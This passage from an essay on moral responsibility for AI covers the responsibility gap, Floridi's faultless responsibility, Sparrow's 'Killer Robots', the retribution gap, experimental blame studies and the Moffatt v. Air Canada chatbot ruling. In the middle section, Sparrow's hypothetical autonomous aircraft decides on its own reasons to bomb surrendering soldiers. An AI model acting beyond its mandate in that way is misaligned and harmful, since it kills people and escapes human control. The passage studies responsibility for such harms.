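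The gap Matthias described is the culpability gap, and source accountability does not narrow it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation. Agreeing that the machine was the source of the harm reduces neither problem.

The gap in moral accountability concerns answerability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include the doctor who cannot explain a program's diagnosis, but also engineers who never discuss with their colleagues the purpose of what they are building. If the doctor knows that the program was the source of a mistake, she knows where to send her questions, but she still cannot explain the diagnosis to the patient.

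Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Software tends to move decisions from the officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms, whom the public cannot question. Virginia Eubanks described contractors who could not or would not say why the welfare benefits systems they ran in some US states had failed. A family whose payments have stopped probably already knows that a computer stopped them, but it still needs the name of someone who has to answer its letters.

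Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty of those who design or use a system to ensure that it does not harm other people and, ideally, that it does them good. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who sincerely believes that she benefits the public by making comfortable products, and that their effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. Other people know their duty but lack the skill or the will to carry it out.

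Floridi's theory has most to offer here because of its tolerance, not its definition of accountability. If the makers of the robot dog had been required to set a tolerance for collisions with toddlers, they would at least have considered the risk. But the theory has no rule about who must set the tolerance.

### Fatalists and deflationists

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a fatalist, along with Robert Sparrow, who applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Fatalists present the gap as new and intractable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn, and that the fatalists overlook the other three gaps.

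*Higher-Order Responsibility* uses a result about committees to support the claim that responsibility gaps are not new. In these committees, several people judge options, such as job candidates, on several criteria. Braham and van Hees showed in 2018 that only a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome, can avoid both a responsibility gap and what they call "fragmentation" of responsibility. People who want to decide together may therefore have to accept one or the other.

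Calling Matthias a fatalist is a little unfair, because he denied only that traditional ways of assigning responsibility could bridge the gap. He ended his paper by urging people to address it in moral practice and legislation. He sounded gloomier in a 2023 interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, saying that there was still no accepted solution and that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss". But he also moved closer to his critics by saying that AI was not the main problem, because societies had long tolerated a much bigger gap around large companies and the rich.

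Deflationists think that the gap is neither new nor much of a problem. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse even though nobody is to blame, and that society accepts this if people have taken all reasonable precautions. They would accept learning machines on similar terms, if society reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and sets the tolerance for failure as low as is technologically feasible.

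Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they find this answer close to circular, because the debate is about whether anyone can set a reasonable standard of care for AI, as engineers can for bridges. They also fear that a standard based on technical feasibility leaves the decision to engineers, who might honestly conclude that they had done enough when the public would disagree. Courts judging medical negligence have tended to stop relying only on the profession's opinion, partly because that opinion can reflect its members' interests. The same criticism applies to Floridi's tolerance if the company that runs the mail filter sets it alone.

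John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, goes further than Simpson and Müller, arguing that responsibility gaps are sometimes good. During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors had to choose which patients got a ventilator. Such choices can leave a moral stain even on somebody who chooses well, and a machine could spare people that. Matthias answered in the same newspaper article that letting the AI decide is worse than throwing dice, because dice are at least random, whereas an AI's decisions rest on somebody's values in a form that few people can see.

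Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to prevent responsibility gaps by designing systems for "meaningful human control". One of its conditions, "tracing", requires that, for each relevant action of a system, at least one person understands what the system can and cannot do and knows that others may legitimately hold her to account. Their example is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber's managers, who chose to test unfinished features on public roads, and the state authorities, who allowed it in the hope of attracting technology companies, may share the culpability and owe the public an explanation.

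This also gives them an answer to Matthias's central step. A manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour cannot use that unpredictability as an excuse. But they admit that some learning systems, which can reprogram themselves in ways that no longer demonstrably follow human reasons, may be incompatible with meaningful human control. For those systems, the only way to avoid the gap is not to use them, which Matthias dismissed as unrealistic.

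### Faultless responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to the challenge that computers pose to responsibility. One is to reconsider what a moral agent is, as Floridi and Sanders did in 2004. The other is to rethink responsibility itself, as Floridi later did in *Faultless responsibility* (2016).

Floridi considers harm that results from many actions, none of which is good or bad in itself. Suppose Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause a disaster that neither intended. If responsibility requires intention, nobody is responsible. Floridi concludes that in such cases we should first ask whether the people or things affected are better or worse off, and only then who caused the change.

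In this mechanism, people first identify the harmful outcome, then the network of agents whose interactions caused it, which may include programs as well as people. They hold every agent in the network equally and fully responsible by default, whatever it intended. They then correct the outcome through laws, codes of conduct, incentives or social pressure, and repeat the process until the result is acceptable. An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved. Everyone must know about the arrangement in advance, and know that the others know, so that they restrain themselves and one another before any harm occurs.

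Floridi borrows the idea of default responsibility from strict liability, the legal rule that somebody may have to pay for harm without having been at fault. The usual examples are keepers of animals and makers of defective products. He takes inspiration from the law but does not copy it, and he assigns responsibility to the individual agents rather than to the network as a whole.

Two Dutch court cases show how this might work. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. In 1948, the Supreme Court ruled that when a third joins, all three are fully responsible, because each of them can easily end the violation. On one river, the law allowed up to three boats to moor side by side. When a fourth tied up next to them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because it would have been much harder for the others to move.

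The boats are a better guide to Floridi's proposal than he acknowledges. The court excused the first three because they had little power to correct the situation, and Floridi likewise suggests that responsibility might vary with each agent's ability to avoid the bad outcome. Control is therefore still relevant, as it is in Matthias's argument, but lack of it is now a defence. Floridi presumes that a person is responsible until she shows that she lacked control, whereas Matthias requires somebody to show that she had it.

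Floridi takes the name of the mechanism, back propagation, from the training of neural networks, but the comparison does not fit very well. In training, the algorithm works out how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts each weight accordingly, leaving alone any weight that would make no difference. Floridi's scheme instead begins by assigning full responsibility to everyone. To divide that responsibility as training divides an error, people would have to know how much each agent contributed, which they often cannot find out.

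The proposal also differs greatly from his earlier view, under which the source of an evil was responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. In 2016, he drops that condition. An agent that is causally accountable is "therefore" morally answerable, which he explains as open to praise or blame, at least until somebody overrides this. He has also stopped recommending that people give up the search for a responsible individual. He complains that too often "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility", and makes everyone in the network responsible to prevent this.

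The change has less clear implications for the machine. The agents in the network need only be autonomous, interactive and able to learn, and Floridi says that some artificial agents qualify. Taken literally, this makes a learning program open to blame, an idea he earlier called ridiculous. He could avoid this by citing another passage, which says that faultless responsibility is meant to prevent evil and foster good, not to blame or punish. A program's share of responsibility would then consist of being modified, much as in his list of censures, and a person's share would consist of duties and incentives. But then "responsible" no longer means what it meant in 2004, and the proposal deals with some of the other responsibility gaps but leaves the culpability gap open.

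Floridi accepts that faultless responsibility may be unfair. He replies that some of the unfairness is tragic, and that telling people about the rule beforehand reduces the rest. He also sees that faultless responsibility might make people too cautious. If using a common pasture even once made a farmer fully responsible for its ruin, nobody would graze a cow there. He suggests incentives to take reasonable risks, and something like insurance. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the problem of distributing responsibility among many contributors is not specific to AI.

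European law is about to apply strict liability to some of the harms that Matthias had in mind. A new directive on defective products has been in force since December 2024, and member states must implement it by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It expressly counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after that date (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains that manufacturers remain liable when a product keeps learning after its sale and develops harmful behaviour. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) adds that it also matters when the product leaves the manufacturer's control.

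Matthias wrote that the maker of a learning machine could not be "morally responsible or liable" for what the machine did. The directive separates liability from moral responsibility, since a manufacturer can owe compensation without deserving blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability alone, because it does nothing about risky conduct that causes no provable harm, and a rich company may simply pay compensation.

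The directive also assigns the burden of proof differently from Floridi's scheme. If the galloping robot dog injured a child, the family would have to show that the robot was defective, but not that anyone at the manufacturer had been careless. Under Floridi's scheme, the parents who switched the robot on would belong to the network that caused the injury, so they would start out as responsible as the manufacturer and would have to show why they should not be.

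## Autonomous weapons and the wish to punish someone

If a robot dog injures a child, the family might be content with compensation and a recall. But after a war crime, most people want somebody to stand trial. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who that should be if a machine chose the target.

In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow imagines a crewless aircraft, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft did not malfunction, fully understood the situation and had reasons for what it did. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps it wanted revenge for other robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would face war crimes charges.

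Sparrow argues that an army fights justly only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, and that otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin. He thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened. He also argues that without a responsible person there is nobody to prosecute, which would make war crimes more common. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible, which he sees as part of what is wrong with landmines.

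Sparrow's condition requires moral and legal responsibility, not just causal responsibility. An army therefore could not meet it by calling the aircraft accountable in Floridi's sense. The army could ground the aircraft and delete its software, which might save other prisoners, but nobody would be responsible for the deaths it had already caused.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

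The programmer is responsible if she was negligent, but Sparrow thinks a weapon could cause harm without any negligence on her part. The manufacturer may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. Like Matthias, Sparrow also thinks the programmer loses control of a weapon that learns. He compares blaming her for what it does to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

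Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks this is right for existing weapons. But applying the same rule to an autonomous weapon treats it as an inaccurate gun, when its makers advertise it as better than ordinary weapons at hitting the right target. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't fully determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish her for its choice.

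Much depends on what "really chooses" means. Sparrow calls an agent autonomous if its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, and he says that nobody else can then be responsible for them. Calling the aircraft autonomous in this sense already implies that its commander is not responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders define autonomy much more weakly, and a weapon could easily meet their definition while its commander remained as responsible as any artillery officer.

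Human soldiers are autonomous in Sparrow's sense, yet a court can convict a commander who should have known that her troops would kill prisoners and did nothing to prevent it. Like the supervisor in the hospital, she answers for her own failure, while her troops answer for the killings. An officer who launched the aircraft knowing that it might attack prisoners could be guilty of a similar failure.

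The last candidate is the aircraft. Sparrow grants that a machine can cause a death, but he thinks people can hold it morally responsible only if they can imagine punishing it. He considers docking the robot's wages, if it earned any, restricting its movements, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors, and destroying it. These measures might satisfy people's need for revenge, but Sparrow assumes that a punishment must make the offender suffer, and he finds it hard to imagine any of them making a machine suffer.

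The suffering would also have to be morally compelling to people. A soldier's widow would not accept that the robot had suffered enough because its gears had gone unoiled or it could no longer play chess online. People would have to be able to sympathize with the robot and, if they later found that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something. A machine like that would be a moral person, and Sparrow points out that an army would then gain nothing by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

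The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes seriously a possibility that Sparrow dismisses: that robots themselves could be morally responsible. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer, though he does not claim to have proved it impossible. He claims only that an aircraft could make complex decisions faster than any human, and so escape its commander's control, long before anyone had reason to pity it.

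Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that the adults who sent him do not control, but he does not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Convicting the officer who deployed the weapon would be unfair to her, but convicting nobody would fail the people it killed. He concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons.

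Sparrow also considers requiring a human operator to approve every attack. He thinks this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but that armies would be under pressure to drop the requirement. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the link between the operator and the aircraft. Once one country removed its operators, the others would have a strong incentive to follow. Even while operators remain, they may depend on software to tell them which aircraft are hostile, which would again make it unclear who is responsible for the software's mistakes.

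### Killings for which nobody is to blame

The comparison with child soldiers is the weakest part of Sparrow's argument, and Simpson and Müller use it against him in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015, in print 2016). The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and forced them to kill. Simpson and Müller see no gap in responsibility for those killings, because the army's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants armed the children and led them into action. It is negligent to give someone a task he isn't competent to do, such as letting a learner driver go out alone. If the surrendering soldiers died because a general had sent out a machine with the judgement of a child, the general would be to blame.

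They think a different gap exists for simpler machines whose aims the programmers have fixed. As with bridges, this gap depends on how much failure society tolerates. Suppose a regulator allows an anti-malarial drug to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. A patient who hallucinates cannot tell from his own case whether the drug fails that standard. If the drug meets it, the manufacturer may still owe him compensation, but nobody is to blame for selling a drug that is valuable overall.

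Similarly, a regulator might permit a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Simpson and Müller say that nobody would be blameworthy for those deaths, although each would be tragic and would infringe the victim's right not to be attacked. Under Floridi's definition, a weapon that stayed within this tolerance would be a morally good agent. That is an odd description of a weapon that has killed a farmer in his field, and Simpson and Müller don't need it because they discuss what the people behind the weapon may permissibly do.

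They also explain how strict the tolerance has to be, which Floridi leaves largely to whoever sets it. Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough, because a policy can do this by exposing a few people to more danger for the benefit of everyone else. To show this, they borrow two policies (E and F) from the philosopher James Lenman and add two of their own. Each case involves 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying if nobody intervenes, so 40 deaths are expected.

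| Policy | Who faces what risk | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people: 1 in 19 million; 1 million people: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people: none; 10 million people: 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone: 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but one million people can reasonably object to it because it makes them five times as likely to die as they were before anyone intervened. Nobody can make that objection to policy G, because everyone is safer than before, though some are safer than others. Policy H would be fairer but is not available in war, since robots remove all risk to one side's soldiers but leave some to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller therefore accept killer robots if they endanger those civilians less than an all-human army would, and if the remaining risk is as low as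 technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet these conditions, particularly where there are few civilians or where targets are easy to recognise, as tanks are by their heat and shape.

The comparison with an all-human army assumes that the war would be fought either way. But a government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may fight more often. If robots halved the danger to civilians in each war but tripled the number of wars, civilians would face about one and a half times as much danger overall. Simpson and Müller regard this objection as serious, and say that they have defended only two necessary conditions for using such weapons justly.

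Their reply is still a good answer to Sparrow on blame. Public authorities must set the tolerance and license each weapon, engineers must build the weapon to meet that tolerance, and commanders must use it only in the permitted conditions. Any of them can be blamed for failing to do so. If they all did their jobs and a farmer died anyway, his widow has nobody to blame, but she can still ask why the army used the weapon, who approved it and how many deaths like his they had thought acceptable. The answers would give her much of what Sparrow says relatives are owed, but she may well want a culprit too.

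### The retribution gap

John Danaher named this problem the retribution gap in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016). He argues that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. As robots cause more and more harm, he expects people will often want retribution when neither the robots nor their makers deserve punishment. He is concerned with everyday robots such as self-driving cars and, unlike Sparrow, does not object to their use.

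Danaher separates the retribution gap from a gap in compensation, which strict liability or an insurance fund can fill. Money does not fill a retribution gap, because people want to punish someone who deserves it. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, fining banks did not satisfy the public, who called for individual bankers to be punished. Danaher thinks retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and that ordinary negligence is not enough. Even when a robot's makers deserve some blame, it may be slight compared with the harm and spread across a large team.

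A retributivist could deny that there is a retribution gap, because if no one deserves punishment, no one is escaping it. Danaher accepts this on the retributivist's own terms. But he worries that people will want someone punished even when no one deserves it, and that if they cannot find a culprit, they may settle for a scapegoat or lose confidence in courts that fail to convict anyone.

This is a problem for Floridi, whose censure (monitoring, disconnecting or deleting the machine) deals with danger but offers nothing to people who want retribution. If the public mistakes deletion for an execution, the result may be the ethics sink that Schmitz and Bryson fear, but if it sees that deletion is only maintenance, it may angrily blame the operator who was watching the screen. Either way, the public's wish for retribution affects whether censure works as Floridi intends, although his definitions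 do not mention it.

Floridi could reply that a wish for retribution does not justify itself. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) supports this reply. It treats the wish as a moral intuition and argues against relying on it with a debunking argument, which casts doubt on a belief by explaining where it comes from. If that is right, people have a reason to restrain the wish. Danaher even sees the gap as an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to depend less on retribution. But explaining to a grieving family where its anger comes from is unlikely to make it less angry, so officials would still have to deal with the wish, whether or not it is justified.

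Some of Danaher's critics propose filling the gap by extending the military idea of command responsibility to companies. Senior managers would answer for whatever their robots did, and would know this before releasing them. Danaher thinks this might work and that it would encourage companies to build in safeguards such as an off switch. But a manager is not reckless just because she knew the rule in advance, so the rule might make it easier to punish her when she doesn't deserve it.

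### What people say in experiments

Danaher's premise is partly empirical. He cites experiments in which people pay to punish those who break a group's rules, and research by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley (2008), who found that people punish according to how wrong an act was, even if they say they favour deterrence. These findings concern human offenders, and whether people feel the same about a machine is a separate question.

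Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared a human, a company and a robot that did the same thing. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 513 who were attentive enough. Each person read one version of a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. Either rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed, or a dry season follows and many people become seriously ill. About 43 people read each of the 12 versions.

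Participants rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made no significant difference to the wrongness ratings (p = .758). Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered more. Knowledge explained about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors did not explain, compared with about 4 per cent for the type of agent.

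Participants did, however, blame the robot less than the employee or the company when people fell ill. They also blamed a robot that knowingly took the risk less when people fell ill than when nobody did (p = .047). People tend to do the opposite with human beings, blaming them more when the outcome is worse. The result is only just significant at the .05 level, and the corresponding difference for robots that did not know about the pollution was not significant (p = .078), so the finding needs replicating. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when somebody has really been hurt, people look past the robot for a human who is responsible. If so, people may be less likely to make a scapegoat of a robot than Danaher feared, though they could still make one of a human.

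In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked people how responsible various parties were for a legal offence, how aware they were of it and how much punishment they deserved. The parties included humans, AI systems, robots and those whom existing law might hold liable in their place. Participants also said whether they would grant machines assets and physical independence, which the researchers treat as preconditions of legal punishment. The results suggest that people want to punish AI systems but doubt that punishment would be effective or even feasible.

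People who expected punishment of a machine to deter, or to serve as retribution, tended to punish machines more. Among 1,713 participants, the correlations were .34 for deterrence and .28 for retribution. Expectations about deterrence would account for about 12 per cent of the differences in how much people wanted to punish, and expectations about retribution for about 8 per cent, so most of the variation must have other sources. A correlation also cannot show whether people punish because they expect it to work or say that it works because they want to punish.

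Markus Kneer and Markus Christen put Sparrow's case to people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and published the results in 2024 as *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the people who worked with it. This is the result that should most worry Véliz and others who think talk of machine agency lets people escape responsibility. It also differs from Stuart and Kneer's explanation of the robot on the farm, in which people look for someone behind the machine. People may react differently to a weapon that kills soldiers than to a robot that spreads fertiliser.

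The earlier literature does not settle the matter. Bertram Malle and colleagues reported in 2019 that people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions, but Stuart and Kneer could not confirm this. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (March 2025) still described open questions about the public's desire to punish AI. All the numerical results above come from studies published between 2020 and 2024, before many people had seen an AI agent do a day's work on its own, and opinions may have changed since.

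### What a written scenario cannot show

The theory of accountability without responsibility distinguishes between causing harm, doing wrong, deserving blame and deserving punishment. Study participants seem to make some of these distinctions. In the farm study, they judged the robot's action to be as wrong as a human's but blamed the robot less when people fell ill. In Lima and colleagues' study, participants wanted to punish machines but doubted that punishment would achieve anything.

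Unlike Floridi, the participants did not separate the robot's action from its mind. When they could agree either that the robot "knew" about the pollution or only that it "had information" about it, they chose the cautious wording no more often for the robot than for the employee. The story may have encouraged this by telling half of them, before they gave their judgements, that Jarvis "knows this", even though philosophers disagree about whether a machine can know anything.

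The rating scale also doesn't distinguish between something that is not to blame and something to which blame does not apply. For Floridi, blame does not apply to a machine, just as it does not apply to the mislabelled bottle in the hospital, whereas the nurse with an excuse is not to blame. A participant who agreed with him about the robot could only circle 1, for "no blame at all", which is also what she would circle for the nurse. A better test would ask people to choose between "it is not to blame" and "blame does not apply to it". The farm study also had no questions about who caused the pollution or who should be punished for it, so it cannot show whether people keep those questions separate from blame.

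Participants who read about polluted water have also lost nobody, do not have to pay for the punishment and will never learn whether it fell on the wrong person. Carlsmith and Darley found that what people say about punishment often differs from how they actually punish, and there is little reason to expect this to be less true of machines. A scenario can show which reactions people find natural to report, but not whether the widow of a soldier killed by an aircraft would feel that switching it off had settled anything, or whether she would go on looking for the officer.

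Participants' opinions cannot show what machines deserve, either. If most people blamed a ship for sinking, the ship would still not be to blame. Stuart and Kneer accept this, but reply that a widespread habit of blaming machines would eventually matter morally and legally, whether or not it was a mistake.

### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, takes this thought much further. He argues that people never have direct access to one another's minds. A jury decides whether a defendant meant to kill from his behavior and what he says, and everyday blame works the same way. Coeckelbergh thinks that if appearances are good enough for judging human beings, they should be good enough for judging machines. A robot that appeared to act freely and to understand right and wrong would have what he calls virtual moral agency, and people could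 justifiably hold it virtually responsible.

Like Floridi and Sanders, Coeckelbergh wants to avoid arguing about mental states, but he thinks they went about it the wrong way, by widening the definition of a moral agent and describing agents in technical terms as systems. He prefers to start from how people experience the machines they deal with. He also wants to keep the ordinary assumption that a moral agent is responsible, which Floridi gives up.

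For Coeckelbergh, virtual responsibility calls for virtual punishment, which requires only the appearance of suffering. Someone could build a robot that looked unhappy when people scolded it. Such a robot would address Danaher's gap by letting people satisfy their desire for revenge without hurting anyone. Coeckelbergh sees the attraction but is uneasy. He says that unless satisfying revenge is itself a benefit, such punishment does nothing to make society safer and seems likely to dehumanise it.

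Experiments support his view as a description of how people assign blame. According to Danaher, a study by Pamela Hinds and colleagues (2004) found that people thought robots less responsible the less human they looked. Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people blamed a delivery robot more if it had more autonomy and less if it explained what it was doing. Danaher objects that a robot's looks and explanations should not affect whether it is to blame. He also warns that companies could exploit these reactions by designing robots that draw blame away from the company.

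Coeckelbergh could answer that some judgements based on appearances are better than others, and that an investigator who looks carefully will not be fooled. But a machine's appearance is weaker evidence than a person's. A defendant's tears are usually some evidence of what he feels, because nobody designed him to cry in court. If a company trained its weapon to express remorse, an investigator who knew about the training could explain the remorse without supposing that the weapon felt any. She would still be going by appearances, but her evidence would include how the machine was made, which would lead her back to the company.

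In 2009 Coeckelbergh thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent, and that anyone was unlikely to build one that did soon. Chatbots that apologise and give reasons have since made this less certain, although a chatbot that apologises is still far from the free, imaginative agent he had in mind. Until such a machine appears, he wants people to blame users and designers for the harm that machines do, unless they can show they were not responsible. In the case of Sparrow's aircraft, people would first blame the officer who launched it and the engineers who built it, and either could respond by showing what precautions they had taken.

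## The Air Canada chatbot: can a company let its software take the blame?

Air Canada tried before a Canadian tribunal to escape responsibility for its chatbot's mistake by blaming the chatbot. Critics of holding machines accountable had long feared such a move, because they think that once people call a program accountable, its makers and owners will use it to avoid responsibility themselves.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's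 issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel.

Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day and later one for the return flight, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months, and on 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The representative also said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still did not get the refund.

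By then, the airline had begun to do what Floridi recommends. It had found the source of the error and planned to modify it, without first working out who had written the faulty answer. This may have helped later passengers, but Moffatt had still paid the full fare.

### The airline's defence

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, noted that the airline did not explain why. He took it to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The wording is his, and the airline may never have made the argument so bluntly.

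Rivers answered that the chatbot, although interactive, was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It made no difference whether a passenger read the information on a fixed page or got it from a chatbot.

Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had carelessly given wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Rivers found for Moffatt on each point. Air Canada said that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site, but it did not explain why customers should trust one page more than another or check one part of the site against the rest. It also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, without giving the tribunal a copy.

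He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. By his own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. He gave the price of the two tickets as $1,630.36, but the prices he listed add up to $1,640.36. He also gave the discounted cost of the outward flight as $474.23, but its parts add up to $464.23. Both errors favoured the airline.

The decision is weaker evidence about intelligent machines than its fame suggests. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted that apparently nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it, so we cannot tell whether it could change its own rules, as Floridi and Sanders require of an artificial agent. Rivers also did not have to consider an airline that had tested its chatbot carefully and was still surprised by it. The decision does not bind the courts, because it came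 from a small-claims tribunal. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, valued it for reaffirming an established principle about what organisations are responsible for, rather than for making new law.

### The computer as scapegoat

Nissenbaum had described this excuse in her 1996 essay on accountability in a computerised society. One of her examples was a ticket agent who blames the computer for lost bookings. She thought the excuse sounded reasonable because the computer often did play a part in the error. But once people have one explanation, they tend to stop asking what anyone did, and nobody has to answer for the harm.

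Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) returned to the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum, one of the co-authors, had identified earlier. People shift blame to computers "as if they were moral actors". They lose track of who did what when many people contribute to an outcome. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, and the industry owns software without accepting liability for it.

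Three of these barriers appear in Moffatt's case. Air Canada blamed the chatbot, relied on contract terms to avoid liability, and did not tell the tribunal who had built the system. It did not claim that the error was unavoidable, which would have been hard to argue when the correct rule was one click away.

Nissenbaum warns about an excuse that, as she describes it, works by treating a computer as a moral actor. Floridi and Sanders propose treating some computers as moral agents. They do not endorse the excuse, but Kneer and Christen's finding that people partly excuse those who work with an autonomous weapon suggests that the proposal could make it easier to believe. Still, Air Canada made its argument without any theory of moral agency, and ticket agents were blaming the computer long before Floridi and Sanders published their proposal in 2004.

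### Johnson's landmine

In *Computer systems*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) tried to explain how computers can matter morally without being moral agents. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions: an agent has an inner state of beliefs, desires and an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the inner state causes that behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on somebody who can be helped or harmed.

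Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. For example, a program's internal states can cause it to send a signal that turns off a patient's life support. Computers fail the first condition because they do not intend to act. To show why intention matters, she imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, including a wish to stop her from doing something terrible. Each has a gun within reach, but only John forms an intention and shoots her. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

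Some writers reply that learning programs are also non-deterministic. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether a program's non-determinism resembles ours in the way that matters morally. That is a reason to withhold judgement, but it doesn't support her much stronger conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents.

It would not trouble Floridi anyway, because he has already said that moral agents need no intentions. Johnson's stronger objection concerns how a machine's behaviour is connected to people.

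She imagines a child who steps on a landmine many years after a battle. No one was operating the mine, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But the designer built it to explode under pressure, and the soldiers chose the field. She argues that it is a mistake to treat the explosion as unconnected with these people, as though the mine were a natural hazard. She says that the mine has "intentionality", by which she means only that its makers set it up to behave in a certain way when triggered.

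Her second example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them, learning which method works best on each kind of machine. After a while neither its designer nor the person who launched it knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, because the program learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn. Designer, program and user act together, and if the designer and user do not understand what they have started, they are taking a risk with other people's computers. This is close to the best answer to Matthias, which is that somebody chose to expose others to the kind of harm that occurred.

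Johnson's account needs some repair before it fits the chatbot. She says that users activate a system by giving it input. Moffatt typed the question, which would make the customer one of the three parties that together misled Moffatt. But in her landmine example, she counts the soldiers who laid the mine as its users, not the child who set it off. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's user was the airline, which put it on the website for its own purposes. A good account of these cases needs a word for whoever puts a machine to work among other people, and lawyers usually use "deployer."

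Johnson also objects to Floridi and Sanders's use of levels of abstraction. She accepts that people can describe a computer at many levels, but thinks a description is useless for settling moral agency if it separates the machine from the people who design and use it. Floridi holds that people must justify their choice of level by its purpose, so he could agree with her about Moffatt. A description of the chat window is enough for correcting the wrong answer, but a description used to decide who owes a passenger money has to include whose website it was.

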